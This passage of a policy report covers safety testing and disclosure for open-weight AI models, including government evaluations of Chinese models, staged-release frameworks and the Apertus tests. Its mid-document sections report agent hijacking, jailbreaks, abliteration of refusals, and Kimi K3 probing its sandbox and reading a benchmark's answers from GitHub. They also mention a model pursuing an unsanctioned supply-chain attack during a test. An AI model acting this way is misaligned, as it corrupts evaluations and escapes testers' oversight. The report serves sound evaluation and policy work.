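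Most of these developers probably did not test a maliciously fine-tuned version before release. A company that ran such a test and got a reassuring result would have had a good reason to publish it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. But some companies may have withheld results because they were bad or because publishing them might help attackers. RAND's researchers could also have missed these tests, unless developers shared unpublished records with them.

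A hospital or government deciding whether to rely on a model gets no more assurance from an unpublished safety test than from no test at all, though the test may have improved the model.

### Open weights without open results

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which grades AI developers on what they disclose, treats the release of weights as a single item among 30 indicators about the model. Other indicators cover the testing:

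- whether the developer evaluated the model's risks before release and disclosed the results at the time of release;
- whether it published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat those risk tests;
- whether it named the outside bodies that evaluated the model before deployment;
- whether it published the code and prompts needed to repeat its tests of safeguards added after the main training.

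A developer can release a model's weights without publishing its safety test results, and a closed developer could publish its results without releasing weights. All ten developers in the survey by Casper and colleagues had released weights, but only one had reported tests of a tampered version of its model. The survey included no closed models, so it doesn't show whether closed developers disclose more.

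Publishing safety test results at release matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the developer can still change a closed model if a later report shows a safety problem.

Even developers that publish results leave out details. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three spring 2025 reports on leading AI models with STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. All three reports included several of the details that STREAM recommends, but they were inconsistent about many others, and all three omitted a few. The paper suggests that developers could adopt each other's best practices and use STREAM as a checklist.

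Readers can misinterpret a score when details of the test are missing. For example, gpt-oss would have scored lower with one attempt at each cyber challenge instead of 12, and readers might have thought it safer. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies on AI evaluation and safety, found no single set of methods that developers apply consistently across leading models. Companies assume different attackers, allow different numbers of attempts, use different judges to decide whether an answer is harmful, and report the results differently.

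Statistical reporting is often limited as well. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, a reader can't tell whether a two-point gap between models is real or due to chance.

Ulurmak and Kurban want reports to keep a model's abilities, its behaviour under attack and its developer's disclosures separate rather than combine them into one safety score. OpenAI's paper on gpt-oss is a good reason to do so, because it puts OpenAI well ahead of Microsoft in the survey of disclosures but can't establish that gpt-oss is safer than Phi-4. A model card is good evidence of the method a developer claims to have followed, but much weaker evidence that its model is safer than a rival's.

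### Reasons for publishing less

The most obvious defence of limited testing is cost. Even one kind of fine-tuning attack can vary in its data, length and training method, and in how strongly each step changes the weights. Casper and colleagues accept that testing every combination would be too expensive. Attackers can also tamper with a model without fine-tuning it, by deleting some of its weights, storing the weights at lower precision, or merging them with another model's. Researchers have studied these methods much less than fine-tuning as threats to safeguards.

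But a developer can run some tests even if it can't run them all. Casper and colleagues point out that some attacks take minutes and cost tens of dollars, at least once the attacker has the data. Attacks on a model with trillions of parameters would cost much more, though a company that could afford to train such a model could presumably afford a few attacks on it. The cost of running tests also doesn't excuse a developer from describing the ones it has already run.

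*The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to decide when a required test is worth the burden it imposes. This burden includes computing, development effort and disruption to a company's infrastructure or releases, according to the AI security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the paper. The first of three steps is to ask whether the test would provide meaningful information about risk. Full malicious fine-tuning of a small, weak model might fail this step. The same test would be much easier to justify for a model near the frontier, where the result could change the decision to release.

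A related defence, that small teams lack the staff for elaborate testing and reporting, may be fair to many developers but doesn't explain the table above. Alibaba, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia are large companies, and none of their reports mentioned testing a tampered version. Casper and colleagues offer a more convincing explanation, that companies currently gain little from this work. Safeguards for open weights take a lot of investment and may fail anyway.

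Secrecy is easier to justify in some fields, such as biological weapons, where the prompts used to test a model's knowledge could help an attacker. The transparency index still credits developers for publishing those prompts. For gpt-oss, OpenAI kept its dangerous questions private but published most of the rest, so the fear of helping attackers is a poor reason to publish nothing.

Defenders of open weights also argue that outsiders can do much of the testing. Nvidia argues in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* that a broad community can examine a model's behaviour, find weaknesses and develop safeguards. This is a real advantage, but outsiders can do more when they know what has already been tried, so it is also a reason for developers to report more fully. Tse and colleagues add that the benefit depends on outsiders having the skills and coordination to act on what they find. Casper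 and colleagues report that several major developers don't consistently promise legal protection to good-faith safety researchers, and that some put legal or technical obstacles in front of them.

### How far below the frontier is far enough

The best argument for publishing less is that many open-weight models are too weak to justify elaborate tests. Tse and colleagues partly accept this. They would require the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit for an open-weight model that surpasses the best closed models. A model that only matches the best closed models would need standardised tests. For a model well below that level, they think simplified evaluation and self-governance by the industry and its community are enough.

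This is sensible for a small model that adds nothing to what people can already download. Deciding which models qualify is hard, though, because Tse and colleagues give no figure for "well below". The best open-weight models trail by roughly half a year, and their developers could plausibly claim either of the two lower categories.

Tse and colleagues would also set a lower capability threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones, since a level of ability that is tolerable behind a company's filters may be too dangerous to release without them. They cite evidence that the gap between a model's dangerous abilities with and without safeguards widens as models get larger, so developers of the largest models have the most reason to measure it.

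A developer can't assume that its model is weak enough for lighter treatment, either. It has to compare the model with existing ones, and Tse and colleagues observe that most current evaluations still don't do this systematically. If a developer skips further tests because of this comparison, it should at least publish the comparison.

### Z.ai's new framework

Z.ai has said more about safety since the RAND review. The survey by Casper and colleagues left all five columns blank for its GLM-4.5. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues, three from Z.ai and five from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published their framework. The framework cites the RAND review in support of tests designed for open weights, and Casper was among those who gave feedback on it.

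The framework would require much more than Z.ai reported for GLM-4.5. Tse and colleagues call worst-case tests under hostile fine-tuning necessary before release. They also want developers to consider other forms of tampering, and auditors to have full access to the weights and the model's internal workings. Under the framework, developers should repeat the relevant tests after any material change to the training data, training methods, model design, tools or release plan. They should also publish detailed model cards, technical reports and evaluation data with the weights.

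The paper also recommends that model cards cover a problem that most discussions of open weights leave out. Many recent models reason at length before they answer, and a harmful plan could appear in the reasoning while the answer looks harmless. A model card should therefore disclose whether this reasoning is switched on, whether the developer's monitoring covers all of it or only the final answer, and what risk remains.

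Tse and colleagues propose that test results determine how a developer releases a model. The developer would release it fully only if the remaining risk were broadly acceptable, even for maliciously fine-tuned versions. If the risk were higher but tolerable, the developer would release the model in stages or to approved users. The developer would suspend the release of any model that crossed a red line, such as one for help with biological attacks.

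These are recommendations, and the framework contains no test results for any Z.ai model. It describes how outside security partners tested GLM-5.3 before Z.ai published the weights, but this account comes from the company's own post on X. Z.ai helped write a demanding standard for publication, which makes its future model cards easier to judge. Under that standard, a model card for a leading Z.ai model would need to report how the model performed after hostile fine-tuning.

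## Government tests of Chinese open-weight models after release

Once a model's weights are public, others can test its safety even if the developer publishes little about its own tests. Since September 2025, CAISI and UK AISI have published test results for leading Chinese models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Most of these tests measure what the models can do, especially in cyberattacks. CAISI has also measured how easily an attacker can misdirect the models or get around their refusals.

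### DeepSeek in 2025

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed the agency to research leading Chinese models and publish the results. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that it had built with universities and other federal agencies.

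The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of the three, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks.

The gap between DeepSeek's models and American ones was wider on security. CAISI built agents, models that use tools such as email to carry out a task, and exposed them to malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's request. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents running on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's refusals, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference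 models.

The hijacking result matters to any company that lets a DeepSeek agent read its email. The jailbreak result matters less for determined attackers, who can fine-tune the model to remove its refusals.

CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking two months later and called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though still behind the leading American models. It solved 40% of the hacking challenges in the Cybench benchmark, no more than V3.1, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%. Kimi scored slightly above GPT-5 on one mathematics contest and beat gpt-oss, the American open-weight model in the comparison, on seven of eight benchmarks.

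The Kimi evaluation also covered political censorship in four languages. CAISI found that the model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese but only 7% in English, so testing only in English would have missed most of this agreement.

### How CAISI measures a lag

CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. To get a single figure from nine benchmarks, the agency borrowed a method from educational testing, item response theory. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question:

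p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here p is the chance that the model solves the task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties together from the results of 35 models. It puts ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The formula therefore predicts that on a task V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

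V4 Pro's ability was similar to that of GPT-5, released about eight months earlier.

| Benchmark | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | Public | 32%, estimated from part of the test | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software faults) | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Private | 44% | 60% | 78% |
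| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Seen by few outsiders | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| FrontierScience | Public | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Three mathematics contests | Public | 96–97% | 92–95% | 96–100% |

V4 Pro matched Opus 4.6 in science and mathematics but fell well behind on hacking, PortBench and the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. CAISI weights five subject areas equally, so ARC-AGI-2 counts as much as the three mathematics contests combined. An agency that weighted the subjects differently could report a shorter or longer lag.

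DeepSeek's reported scores, on benchmarks it selected itself, put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months older. Tuning for public tests probably explains part of the difference between those scores and the government's results. V4 Pro was 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on the public software benchmark and 16 points behind on the private one. But it was also 14 points behind on the hacking challenges, which are public, so tuning doesn't explain the whole difference. DeepSeek had also left the hacking benchmark out of its technical report.

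### GLM-5.2 and the limits of refusals

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the agency's findings with the developer's claims. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding but found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. CAISI also reported figures for cyber capabilities, resistance to hijacking and safeguards, for which Z.ai had published no benchmark results.

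Some of these results were better than DeepSeek's. CAISI tried 31 publicly available hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. The agency then used software that keeps generating new attacks tailored to the model being tested. GLM-5.2 withstood these attacks longer than the other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American models.

CAISI tested whether GLM-5.2 would refuse cybersecurity requests. The model refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests, even with a jailbreak. It refused none of 10 tasks that involved writing working attacks on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, which CAISI presented without any malicious framing. An attacker could apparently get the model's help by not mentioning a malicious purpose.

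GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. The test measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether its answers were correct, so it can't show how useful they would be to someone making a weapon.

### The British study of cyber capabilities

UK AISI had tested open-weight models internally since 2025 and published its first analysis of how far they lag behind the frontier in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which UK AISI chose because each was likely the leading open-weight model when it came out. It compares their release dates with those of closed models that performed similarly.

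The larger part of the study used 70 narrow tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. Of these, 18 were set at the level of people with technical training but little security experience, and 8 at the level of experts with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

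The institute also used cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must plan and carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is just under seven months older.

These comparisons produced the published lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The newer estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. On The Last Ones, V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and wasn't a leading cyber model even then. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer cyber ranges than narrow tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because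 it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

The Chinese models' lower prices partly offset their lag. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run, though those attempts may all fail at the same step.

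The institute warns readers not to extend the result to other capabilities. A model four months behind in hacking could be level or much further behind in biology, which the study didn't test. The result also doesn't indicate when open-weight models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 with much stronger cyber skills than earlier models. The ranges have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-protected company.

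### Kimi K3 before its weights were public

Moonshot made Kimi K3 available on 16 July 2026 and announced that the weights would follow by 27 July. The British and American agencies, UK AISI and CAISI, then tested the model together and published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

The timing made this test less thorough than the ones on downloaded models. The agencies ran only some cyber tests because of the way Kimi K3 was hosted. They based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on a single benchmark, ExploitBench, so they gave that estimate a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models.

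ExploitBench contains 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and measures how far a model gets in turning each one into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target, while the best models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models.

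Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Its safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting any of this. Four closed models had already completed the same cyber range, the best of them in six or seven attempts out of ten, but their developers, unlike Kimi K3's, can still block users.

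UK AISI planned to repeat its lag study on Kimi K3 after the weights were released. As of 25 November 2026, the list of publications on AISI's website did not include a follow-up.

### The Kimi K3 test incident

In early August, the American start-up Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had obtained the answers to a cybersecurity test. *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Paganini, 2026) quotes the company's account at length. That account is less dramatic than the headlines that described an escape from a sandbox, the closed-off environment in which testers run a model.

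Frontier Security built its test with Inspect, UK AISI's open-source testing framework. The sandbox blocked most websites but allowed a few that supply software packages, as well as GitHub, the code-sharing site. Kimi K3 checked which connections worked, copied the benchmark's public repository from GitHub and read the solution in the files. It didn't break through any barrier or attack an outside system.

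Frontier Security and UK AISI disagree about what went wrong. Frontier Security's chief executive, Yaron Singer, accepted that the sandbox had a leak. But he told WIRED that Kimi's use of it suggested the model lacked the same "internal guardrails", according to eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*. UK AISI blamed the tester's configuration, according to Callahan's article for the news site Forkast.

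UK AISI has the better case on the leak, since a test of unaided hacking shouldn't give the model access to the answers. Supporting Singer's point about guardrails would require a comparison with other models in the same faulty sandbox. Some of them would probably have done the same. In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. It later disclosed that Anthropic's closed model Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack during one of AISI's tests.

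The incident is mainly a warning about scores, because Kimi K3 would have received credit for a problem it never solved if Frontier Security had recorded only the final answer. CAISI found a similar fault in its own tests, where agents had discovered a Cybench solution that staff had accidentally left in a configuration file. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains that the agency now uses language models to search its test records for cheating because there are too many for people to read.

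### What others can repeat

Published weights are a fixed set of files, so two laboratories can download them, run them years apart and know that the model hasn't changed. Neither needs the developer's permission, and the developer can't close their accounts, adjust the model during the test or forbid them to publish, as it could with a closed model.

To test GLM-5.2, CAISI staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on rented servers that the agency controlled, without using Z.ai's service. They first reproduced two of Z.ai's own scores to check they had set the model up correctly.

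To repeat the agency's tests in turn, an outsider needs to know exactly how it ran them. CAISI published most of what is necessary for the capability results:

- the version of the model, which stored its weights at reduced precision, as Z.ai's own service apparently does;
- the types of processor and the choice of Z.ai's recommended settings;
- the software that turned the model into an agent, and the limits on how much text it could process;
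- the statistical method and a description of every benchmark.

Such details change the results. When CAISI left out a short instruction that Z.ai recommends for mathematics questions, the scores fell by 5–10%. The two publications from July give different ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2, 21.4% in CAISI's assessment and 24% in the joint one. The gap is nearly three times the standard error in CAISI's assessment, so the agencies probably changed the set-up or the scoring.

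The 10 attack-writing tasks that GLM-5.2 never refused come from ExploitBench, which is public, so outsiders can run tests of that kind. They can't repeat the hijacking tests or the other refusal tests, because CAISI keeps those questions private, along with PortBench. Secrecy protects a test, but PortBench is also CAISI's main evidence against Z.ai's claims about coding, so Z.ai can't check the result that contradicts its claims. UK AISI's study is harder to repeat because the institute describes its tasks and token limits but not the precision of the models or the settings it used.

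An outsider also couldn't reproduce the American models' results. For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview that lack the usual filters and aren't available to ordinary customers. A Chinese university could check GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench but would have to trust CAISI for the American models' scores.

Neither agency made full use of the weights in these studies. CAISI didn't test any version of GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals removed, though it notes that methods for removing them exist and that its safeguard results are therefore a lower bound. UK AISI made no special effort to improve the models' performance and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Malicious fine-tuning of the kind OpenAI carried out on gpt-oss would come closer to the worst case, and a government laboratory could do it without the developer's help. AISI has studied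 fine-tuning on an open protein model, and reported in October 2026 that filtering the training data was an effective safeguard but that fine-tuning might undo it.

### Testing after the fact

These tests can't prevent a release, and anyone can download the models before the results appear. DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, and CAISI's evaluation appeared eight months later. The agency has become much faster since then. It took five weeks with Kimi K2 Thinking, and it published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July 2026, a month after the model came out.

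UK AISI argues that a late test can still help defenders. If open-weight models will match the hacking skills of today's best models in four to seven months, companies and hospitals know roughly how long they have to fix their systems. Measuring this trend is useful, but it does nothing about a particular model that turns out to be dangerous.

Kimi K3 came closest to an exception, because the agencies published their findings four days before the deadline for releasing the weights. A developer that staged its release like this could wait for the result and hold the weights back if it was bad. But Moonshot had already announced its date, and the agencies had managed only a partial test. A staged release would be useful for this purpose only if the gap were longer than 11 days and the developer gave testers proper access.

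### A national agency testing its country's rivals

CAISI evaluates models for a government that wants American companies to win. In the press release on DeepSeek, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the findings showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". An agency in that position might choose the tests and comparisons that make Chinese models look worst.

In the 2026 tests of hijacking and refusals, CAISI ran Opus and GPT-5.5 with all their usual filters and the Chinese models with none. This is the right comparison for a company choosing between a closed service and a model on its own servers, but a poor way to find out whether Chinese developers train their models less carefully than American ones, because the results partly reflect the filters. An American open-weight model such as gpt-oss would be a better comparison for that purpose. CAISI's test of political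 narratives covers only those of the Chinese Communist Party, so it can't detect a bias towards anyone else's.

Independent analysts have also questioned some of the scores. In *Latest open artifacts (#15)*, Lambert and Brand (2025) found that most of CAISI's results for DeepSeek V3.1 were close to the developer's own, but that its score on SWE-bench Verified was far from the developer's. CAISI has since acknowledged that its scores on that benchmark tend to be lower than other testers'. It attributes this to differences in instructions, agent software and token budgets, and it uses the same setup for American models.

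CAISI's main defence is that it committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing V4 Pro's results. It has also published findings that don't suit the Commerce Department. In 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than a comparable American one, but in 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper than its American counterpart on five of seven benchmarks. The British results are also somewhat reassuring, because UK AISI used its own narrow tasks and, like CAISI, found GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6. But the two agencies work together closely, so this is weaker support than a matching result from, say, a Chinese or Swiss laboratory would be.

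The Action Plan chooses which models to test by nationality, which is harder to defend on technical grounds. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3, WAICO and the Hugging Face incident* (2026) criticises both Washington and Beijing for concentrating on who may have AI models instead of what the models do. It urges Britain not to copy any American restrictions on Chinese models, which many British start-ups can't afford to replace.

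In November 2026, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a joint report that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. The concern is legitimate, since a model could in principle behave well in every test and badly in some rare situation. But no test result could rule this out, and the concern applies equally to American models. Published weights at least allow researchers to look for hidden behaviour inside the model.

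## Two open models tested by outsiders before release

Government agencies tested most of these Chinese models only after anyone could download them. Two developers let outsiders test their models before release. Z.ai did so with GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and a group of Swiss public institutions did so with Apertus 1.5, a fully open model. GLM-5.3 is much closer to the frontier, but the Swiss group has disclosed far more about what its testers did and found.

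### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in three steps, according to Tse and colleagues. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then gave more people access and offered the model through an API. It published the weights last, after finishing its safety evaluations and release preparations. The company said it staged the release because the model is dual-use, meaning its abilities could serve attackers as well as defenders.

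The staged release of GLM-5.3 was a change in practice. None of the ten popular developers in the survey by Casper and colleagues, including Z.ai, had reported one. A partner that found something alarming in GLM-5.3 could still have persuaded Z.ai to withhold the weights.

The quality of the testing is much harder to judge. Tse and colleagues cite a statement that Z.ai posted on X on 14 August 2026, but they don't date each step, so the partners may have had days or months to test. They also don't name the partners or report any results. Readers can't tell whether anyone tested a maliciously fine-tuned version, whether the partners found problems, or whether Z.ai changed anything in response. A company could follow the same three steps but ignore its testers and publish the weights on the date it had already planned.

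### Four dimensions of risk

Three months after that statement, Z.ai and Concordia AI published their framework, which covers when a developer should stage a release and when it should not release at all. They adapted it from a general framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The general version handles moderately risky models by checking customers' identities, filtering requests and answers, and overseeing where people use the model. A developer loses all three once it publishes the weights, so Tse and colleagues base their stricter limit for open-weight models on four dimensions:

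- Deployment environment means where people run the model and under what rules. A company with an API largely controls this, but a downloaded model may end up in a hospital, a bank or someone's private project.
- Threat source means whoever or whatever could set off the harm. It includes attackers, operators' mistakes and faults in the model itself.
- Enabling capability means what the model can contribute to a harmful act, especially at the steps where an attacker would otherwise get stuck. For open weights, the developer has to measure what a well-funded group could get out of the model by fine-tuning it.
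- Societal resilience means how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. Secure software raises it, as do companies that screen orders for dangerous DNA and a public that can recognise false information.

Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse a model into four groups. Ordinary users rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine, and professional teams can retrain it fully. The best-resourced actors have money, data and expertise comparable to the developer's. A professional team can also strip out a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download, so a developer can't dismiss a danger just because few people have the skill to cause it.

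The first three dimensions determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth determines how much of that risk society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when it creates more risk than society can absorb. Tse and colleagues recommend a holistic judgement, much as OpenAI did when METR asked for its criteria, and don't score the dimensions or combine them in a formula.

The same model can therefore be too dangerous to release this year and acceptable next year, if defences improve in between. Tse and colleagues refer to the resilience of "the receiving society", but weights posted on Hugging Face are available to every society at once. A developer could reasonably judge by the average country or by the least prepared one, and the framework doesn't specify which.

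The judgement places a model in a green zone (full release), a yellow zone (staged or restricted access) or a red zone (suspension). The developer of a yellow-zone model might, for example, offer an API while it decides whether to release the weights. If a model is found to belong in the red zone after its weights are public, only hosting sites, defenders and others outside the company can still limit the damage.

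### The framework applied to an imaginary model

If a company trains a model that matches the best closed models at attacking computer systems but is far behind them in biology, the framework calls for standardised tests but not necessarily an outside audit.

The company's testers find that the model refuses to attack a simulated corporate network. After they fine-tune it, it takes over the network in three attempts out of ten. The second result matters more because the company expects most customers to run the model behind filters but can't make them do so. Few groups could fine-tune a model this large, but one of them could publish its version for everybody else. Software makers have fixed many of the flaws that the model exploits, but thousands of hospitals and small firms haven't installed the fixes. The company rates the model green for biology and yellow for cyberattacks.

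The company therefore keeps the weights private and gives vetted security firms access to the model for four months so they can find software flaws and report them to the software makers. When the four months end, the company has to decide whether to publish the weights, and the model is as capable as it was at the start. Better refusal training would hardly help because, as Tse and colleagues note, an attacker who wants to undo it can get the model itself to write the harmful training examples.

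Hospitals may also have installed the fixes, which raises resilience and is a good reason to release the weights. A rival may have published an equally capable model, which lowers the marginal risk. That is a weaker reason for release because small increases in risk add up, so Tse and colleagues tell developers to review whether the trend across releases should change their threshold.

Another careful company might have put the same model in the red or green zone. Tse and colleagues expect this, because developers tolerate different amounts of risk. The framework is useful as a list of things to consider before a release. It would be a poor standard for an audit, because an auditor could show that the company had skipped a step but could rarely show that it had chosen the wrong zone.

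Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, published the post "A Safe Path to Open Weights" on 31 July 2026, two weeks before Z.ai's statement. Tse and colleagues cite it to support the point that staged release lets developers and defenders watch how people adopt a model at each step. They also cite it to support the point that open weights help defenders, who can adapt a model and run it on their own machines to look for flaws and respond to attacks.

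These two points conflict somewhat. If defenders benefit from having the weights, a long staged release makes most of them wait for that benefit. A small hospital's security staff, for example, are unlikely to be among the vetted partners. Z.ai's order of access makes most sense if the early partners do more than approve the model, for instance by using it to fix widely used software.

### Who tested Apertus 1.5

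ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre lead the Apertus project. Version 1.5 includes models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the larger of which is a small fraction of the size of Kimi K3. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) describes how the project tested both models before release.

The project gave three outside bodies early access to the models. Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, a security company, tested how useful the models would be for cyberattacks. The Cyber-Defence Campus, part of the Swiss defence department, assessed their overall risk and joined the cyber tests. Spiez Lab, which belongs to the Federal Office for Civil Protection, evaluated what the models could contribute to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The project's own safety team tested these and other areas by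 hand.

Anyone can remove an open model's refusals after release, so the team made a second version of each release candidate using abliteration. This technique finds the direction in a model's internal activity that produces refusals and suppresses it. The outside testers received both versions.

Abliteration is cheaper than OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss and teaches the model nothing new, so a well-funded attacker could make Apertus more dangerous than it was in these tests. But testing an abliterated model probably still captures much of the risk, because removing refusals was one of the two main sources of improvement in OpenAI's biology version.

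### What the tests found

The table gives the main results that Xu and colleagues report. They tested in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. They chose Serbian because it has less training data and many speakers in Switzerland.

| Area | Who tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland and the Cyber-Defence Campus | Limited use to attackers, well below other common open-weight models; answers too inconsistent in format to automate attacks |
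| Chemical, radiological and explosive weapons | The project's team; Spiez Lab had early access | Without refusals, recipes that looked realistic but were too incomplete to follow at home and added nothing to what is on the web |
| Military and other dual-use knowledge | The project's team | Nothing useful, with or without refusals |
| Help with sexual abuse, including of children | The project's team | Fewer harmful answers than Apertus 1.0; without refusals, no more helpful than similar altered models already available |
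| Propaganda in less common languages | The project's team | No text that escaped common free detectors of AI writing |
| Harmful health advice | The project's team | Consistent warnings to the user, except in Serbian |
| False claims about private people | The project's team | Almost always rejected an invented lawsuit, except in Serbian |

The models' refusals were weak. The smaller model complied with 1.3% of harmful requests when researchers made them directly, but with 31.5% when they used human-written jailbreaks. Xu and colleagues say that the main protection against misuse of Apertus is its limited capability. A standard multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge supports a modest version of this claim. The larger model answered 56.7% of the questions correctly, against 57.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3, an older open-weight model of the same size. Apertus contains a fair amount of dangerous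 information, but on this evidence no more than was already available in models people could download.

The weapons results have a significant gap because the team didn't test for help with biological or nuclear weapons. It assumed a moderately skilled attacker working at home, who would lack the equipment for biological weapons and the materials for nuclear ones. Xu and colleagues consider such tests important for frontier models but not a primary concern for a medium-sized one. That may be right, but biology is the field in which companies have worried most about helping novices, and a professional laboratory wouldn't face the same obstacles. Spiez Lab has the expertise to fill this gap and may have done so, but Xu and colleagues report no separate findings from it.

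### How the results fed the decision

The safety team tested every release candidate, and a single risk that was both likely and severe could block the release. The final decision drew on the team's full report on its manual tests and a release recommendation from the project's safety and security lead. Nothing in the published results blocked the release. The team read Orange Cyberdefense's findings and judged that the models' limited usefulness to attackers was no reason to withhold them.

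Some of these judgements rested on comparison with other models. The team knew that Apertus sometimes failed to correct harmful health advice in Serbian, but let the release go ahead because Apertus did better than other commonly used open-weight models. This is a fair answer to the fear that the release makes the world more dangerous, but a Serbian speaker in Zurich who asks a public institution's model about a dangerous remedy would probably expect a higher standard.

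The project has published a summary but not the whole record. It withholds its test criteria because they could help someone misuse a model, and it provides the review report on request. Xu and colleagues say they ran out of time to include a planned benchmark on how people interact with AI. They also left out the results of manual tests on suicide and self-harm because they couldn't be sure the tests measured the right thing.

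A month before the release, a separate group of 15 organisations, with about 50 engineers and other experts, checked whether the models were ready to use. The clearest case of outsiders changing the model came when one of them, OnPrem.ai, traced a fault in the larger model to an incorrect configuration file. After asking another program for information, the model sometimes kept writing and made up the reply. The project corrected the file, and OnPrem.ai confirmed the correction before release. Nobody had classed this as a safety test, but an invented reply could be serious for someone who relies on the model to look up a patient's medication.

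People who download Apertus must accept an acceptable use policy, and the project can then send them updates. Developers of open-weight models often don't know whom to warn about a fault, and this partly solves that problem. But the licence lets anyone republish the models, so the project can't send updates to people who download them from somewhere other than its own pages.

### What public data and code add to an audit

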